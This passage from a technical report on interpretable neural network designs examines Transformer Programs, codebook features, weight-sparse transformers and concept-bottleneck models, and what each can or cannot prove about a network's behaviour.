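| Two categorical variables | A category | 64 rows | 64 rows |
| Two categorical variables | A real number | 64 rows | At most 512 rows |
| Two real numbers | A category | Not practical | 64 rows |
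| Two real numbers | A real number | Not practical | Not practical, unless B follows a simple rule |

In the second row, A can produce at most 64 different numbers, one for each pair of inputs, so B still has a limited number of cases. A real-valued output causes no trouble if the inputs are few and discrete.

Real-valued inputs are a bigger problem. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so two of them have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take about 585 years to try at a billion per second. Trying every combination of discrete inputs also becomes impractical as their number grows. With 20 categorical variables instead of two, A would have 1.2 × 10¹⁸ possible inputs.

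In the third row of the table above, B has a complete lookup table, which might include an entry for writing 2 when A writes 5 and the token is "b". But a reader can't tell from the code which sentences make A write 5, and so can't tell when each part of B's rule applies. The same is true of every module that reads B's output.

Knowing each component's inputs lets us trace how far the influence of an opaque component spreads. In an ordinary transformer, every module can read the whole residual stream, so one opaque component can affect everything after it. In a Transformer Program, each head reads at most three variables. Suppose a model has three layers of eight heads, each head picks its variables at random, and one head in the first layer is opaque. On average, about two heads in the second layer would read its output, and three or four in the third would depend on it directly or indirectly,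 leaving about 17 of the 24 heads unaffected.

If the opaque head were in the last layer, no other head would depend on it. But the classifier takes every variable as input, so the final answer depends on the opaque head whichever layer it is in. So an explanation of the answer is incomplete even if almost every module is readable.

### What a limit on the output still proves

A checker can sometimes prove that the answer is right without knowing what the opaque component does. Suppose the opaque component, A, writes one of eight categories, and another component, B, reads it. The checker can try all eight. If B returns 2 for the token "b" in every case, then B always returns 2 for that token, whatever A writes.

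This takes a lot of computation when the component writes a separate value at every position. With seven positions, there are 8⁷ combinations, or about 2.1 million, for each input string. The checker may also test combinations that A would never produce, and so fail to prove a true claim.

A guarantee that depends on numerical scores survives only if the winning label's lead is larger than the opaque components could erase. In the retrained histogram program, the correct label for seven copies of the symbol 4 leads the label 6 by 13.4 points. If the program also had an opaque component that could raise or lower each score by at most 5 points, the lead would shrink to 3.4 points at worst, so the label 6 still couldn't win. In the frequency-ranking program whose two highest-scoring labels were less than 0.005 points apart, the same limit wouldn't guarantee which label wins.

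These limits add up, so three such components could together change the gap by 30 points, more than twice the lead in the histogram example. A design with many opaque components therefore needs tight limits or large leads.

Some guarantees come from the network's structure rather than from numerical bounds. If an opaque network chooses where a head attends, but the head still copies a token from exactly one position, the head's output is always a token from the input. A program that builds its answer only from such copies can still choose the wrong word, but only from words that appear in the input.

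### Does the adaptive program contain its gate?

In Lai-Dang and colleagues' Adaptive Transformer Programs, each categorical head blends its matching rule with continuous scores, a design called uncertainty-aware attention. It combines the two attention patterns as

*g* × (matching pattern) + (1 − *g*) × (score pattern),

where *g* is a number between 0 and 1. The opaque component is the gate, the small network that sets *g*. Its only input is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the matching pattern and the reference pattern, a measure that is 0 for identical patterns and at most 0.69 for completely different ones.

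The programs printed in the paper contain neither the gate nor the scores. An appendix shows two heads from a double histogram program, each written as an ordinary matching rule followed by the usual function that selects the nearest match. Lai-Dang and colleagues say that extraction works much as in the original design, and that the gate's effect shows up in the rules the model learns. They list score functions among the components they extract, but their examples don't include one. The paper doesn't link to the code, and no public version appears to exist.

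A program can safely leave out the gate and scores if they only guided training. If the trained network still uses them to choose positions, a program without them does not match the network exactly.

The published formulas suggest that the gate may have little effect by the end. The reference pattern starts uniform and approaches the matching rule's choice as the temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01. At 0.01, only 0.3% of the reference pattern is still uniform. If the matching pattern has concentrated on one of eight positions, the divergence is about 0.001, whichever position it is. The gate then receives almost the same input every time, so *g* is practically constant.

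When the head picks a single position and the score pattern's weights add up to one, it always follows the matching rule if *g* stays above one half, because the rule's choice gets a weight of at least *g* and any other position gets at most 1 − *g*. Leaving out the scores would then not change which position the head picks. If *g* is below one half, a high score elsewhere can override the rule. Lai-Dang and colleagues don't report the final values of *g*, so it is unclear which case applies.

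The comparison of attention types doesn't settle the question either. On double histogram, continuous scores alone reached 79.68%, well below the version labelled uncertainty-aware attention. But that version has the same score as the complete adaptive design, which includes two other changes. On frequency ranking, where a separate test isolates it, uncertainty-aware attention improved accuracy by only 0.9 points.

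The smallest histogram task has only 335,922 possible inputs, so someone with the trained model could easily run both the network and the program on all of them. If the outputs agreed on every input, that would prove the program matches the network exactly on that domain, even if nobody understood the gate.

### Formulas and pruned programs

The Discrete Transformer, which computes with ordinary numbers, keeps its record of known inputs, but its fitted formulas approximate the network with a measured error instead of matching it exactly. A typical error below 0.01 on recorded inputs doesn't limit the largest error on other inputs. A proof about the formula therefore applies to the network only if someone also proves a limit on the error across the whole domain.

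The pruned D-RASP programs, which only have to agree with the original model on 90% of inputs, support a weaker conclusion. Suppose someone proves that such a program is right on all 335,922 inputs in a domain, and it agrees with the network on exactly 90% of them. The network is then right on at least 90% of the inputs, but it could be wrong on as many as 33,592. The proof doesn't show which ones, and the errors could all fall on one important kind of input.

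### Codebook features

Some designs for larger models make internal states easier to label without turning the network into a program. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) fine-tuned existing language models so that each attention head or feed-forward layer had to output a sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a fixed list. This list, the codebook, typically has 10,000 codes. The network picks the codes closest in direction to the original output.

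The largest model had 410 million parameters and 24 layers. The table shows the loss of different versions when predicting the next token in Wikipedia articles after fine-tuning (lower is better).

| Model | Codes in use at a time | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | No codebook | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| Same, codebook for each attention head | 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| Same, codebook for each attention head | 8 | 2.74 | 46.68% |
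| Same, codebook for each feed-forward layer | 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% |
| 160 million parameters | No codebook | 2.72 | 46.75% |

With eight codes per head, the larger model does about as well as an ordinary model with less than half as many parameters. It generates text at about half the original speed when it uses a fast search for the nearest codes, and at less than a third of the original speed when it doesn't.

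The codes make each output discrete, but choosing eight codes out of 10,000 allows about 2.5 × 10²⁷ possible outputs (91 bits), too many for a lookup table. In the version with codebooks only on attention heads, the feed-forward layers still write unrestricted real numbers into the residual stream. Every module can read the whole stream, so the design doesn't guarantee known inputs either.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to a Transformer Program, Tamkin and colleagues trained a four-layer model on sequences from a simple machine with 100 states, each of which can be followed by ten others. Each head and feed-forward layer used one code, so every module's output was effectively a single categorical variable. The share of valid moves between states fell from 96.77% to 63.65%. Allowing 128 codes at a time, from a codebook twice as large, raised it to 95.82%.

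Even the version with single codes would be hard to write out as tables. In a test on about 10,000 sequences, the modules in the first two layers each used between 11 and 1,027 different codes. A module that reads all ten of those outputs could receive about 1.3 × 10²¹ combinations, although many may never occur. If it read only two of them, as in a Transformer Program, its table would need fewer than 700,000 rows. Discrete values therefore help much less when the design doesn't also limit what each module reads.

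The codes do provide a way to find and change parts of the model's behaviour. In the state-machine model, codes identified the current state with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing one state's codes with another's made the model predict as if it were in the other state. This is good evidence about what the codes do, but it comes from tested examples and doesn't establish any of the four guarantees.

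### Weight-sparse transformers

Weight-sparse transformers restrict the connections instead of the values. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which almost all weights are zero. Only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept.

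Most of their models had eight layers and 2,048 numbers per position in the residual stream, and read up to 256 tokens of Python code. They were much wider than published Transformer Programs, and they predicted the next token in realistic code instead of solving a single puzzle.

The design comes close to guaranteeing that each module's inputs are known. If the weight between a neuron and one of the 2,048 residual channels is zero, the neuron never reads that channel directly. The channel can still affect the neuron indirectly in two ways. The network rescales all channels by their overall size before each module reads them, so every channel has a small influence on the others. It also keeps only the largest quarter of the values at many points, so one value can cause another to be dropped. A strict record of what each module depends on would have to include both effects.

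Gao and colleagues used the sparse connections to look for circuits, the small parts of a network that handle particular tasks. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as possible, replacing the removed values with their averages. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

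The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. Two neurons in the first layer detect an opening quotation mark and record its type, and a head in a later layer copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have a total of only 41 connections to the rest of the network. A circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested is harder to isolate because its six channels have 283 connections. Parts left out of the description have another 1,217.

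These circuits only approximate the model. Pruning stops at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Each circuit applies only to its own task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing values with averages is an imperfect test.

A complete listing isn't possible either, because many values carry information in their size. The nesting circuit represents depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, and found that the complete model closed long nested lists wrongly. Ordinary models with similar abilities made the same mistake. Understanding part of a model can therefore help people correctly predict its errors, even without a proof.

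One dense component, a table with a row and column for each of the 2,048 tokens, remains fully readable. It adds a score to every possible next token based only on the current token. Although it contains about 4.2 million real numbers, anyone can look up the scores it adds for a given token, as with the scores in a Transformer Program's classifier.

Sparse models need much more computing power than codebooks do. They use 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models with similar abilities, partly because graphics cards handle scattered weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability, and they don't expect sparse models to match the abilities of the most advanced models.

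Most of the important weights also remain unexplained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an automated search for a readable rule for each weight. In sparse models, the search found rules for up to 20–30% of the non-zero weights that have a large effect on predictions, compared with at most 3% in ordinary models. The paper tested these rules on a separate collection of text or code, which can't establish that they hold for every input.

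### Connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one

Because large sparse models take a lot of compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use small ones to explain ordinary models. They trained a sparse model together with bridges, placed before each attention and feed-forward layer, that translate the ordinary model's internal state into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards translations that let one model take over from the other partway through and still make similar predictions.

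They tested this on two pairs of four-layer models. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark's type and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to use the other type. A similar change to the record of how a line of code should end had a weaker effect.

Even a perfect understanding of the sparse model would not guarantee that the ordinary model works the same way. The bridges between them are approximate, and training covers only runs that switch once between the models, not every possible mixture of their layers. A connection missing from the sparse model could still exist in the ordinary one. To transfer a proof, someone would have to bound the translation error for every input in the domain, as with a fitted formula.

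### Concept-bottleneck language models

In a concept-bottleneck language model, a neural network scores the text on a list of named concepts, such as "legal language" or "negative opinion", and a readable linear layer turns these scores into a prediction. Only the linear layer has to be simple, so the network before it can be a large pretrained model.

The last layer resembles the classifier in a Transformer Program, and a reader can list exactly how much each concept adds to each possible answer. But an opaque network produces the concept scores, so nothing guarantees that their names are accurate. For example, a score called "legal language" might also respond to long sentences, and a reader couldn't tell this from the final layer.

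We can still prove that if someone fixes a concept's score at zero, that score can't affect the prediction, whatever the opaque network does. The concept itself may still have an effect, because other scores can carry the same information.

Designers can also preserve accuracy by adding an unlabelled path that bypasses the concepts, but the named concepts then explain only part of each prediction. If designers limited how much this path can add to any answer's score, proofs would still be possible for predictions with a large enough lead, as in the histogram example.
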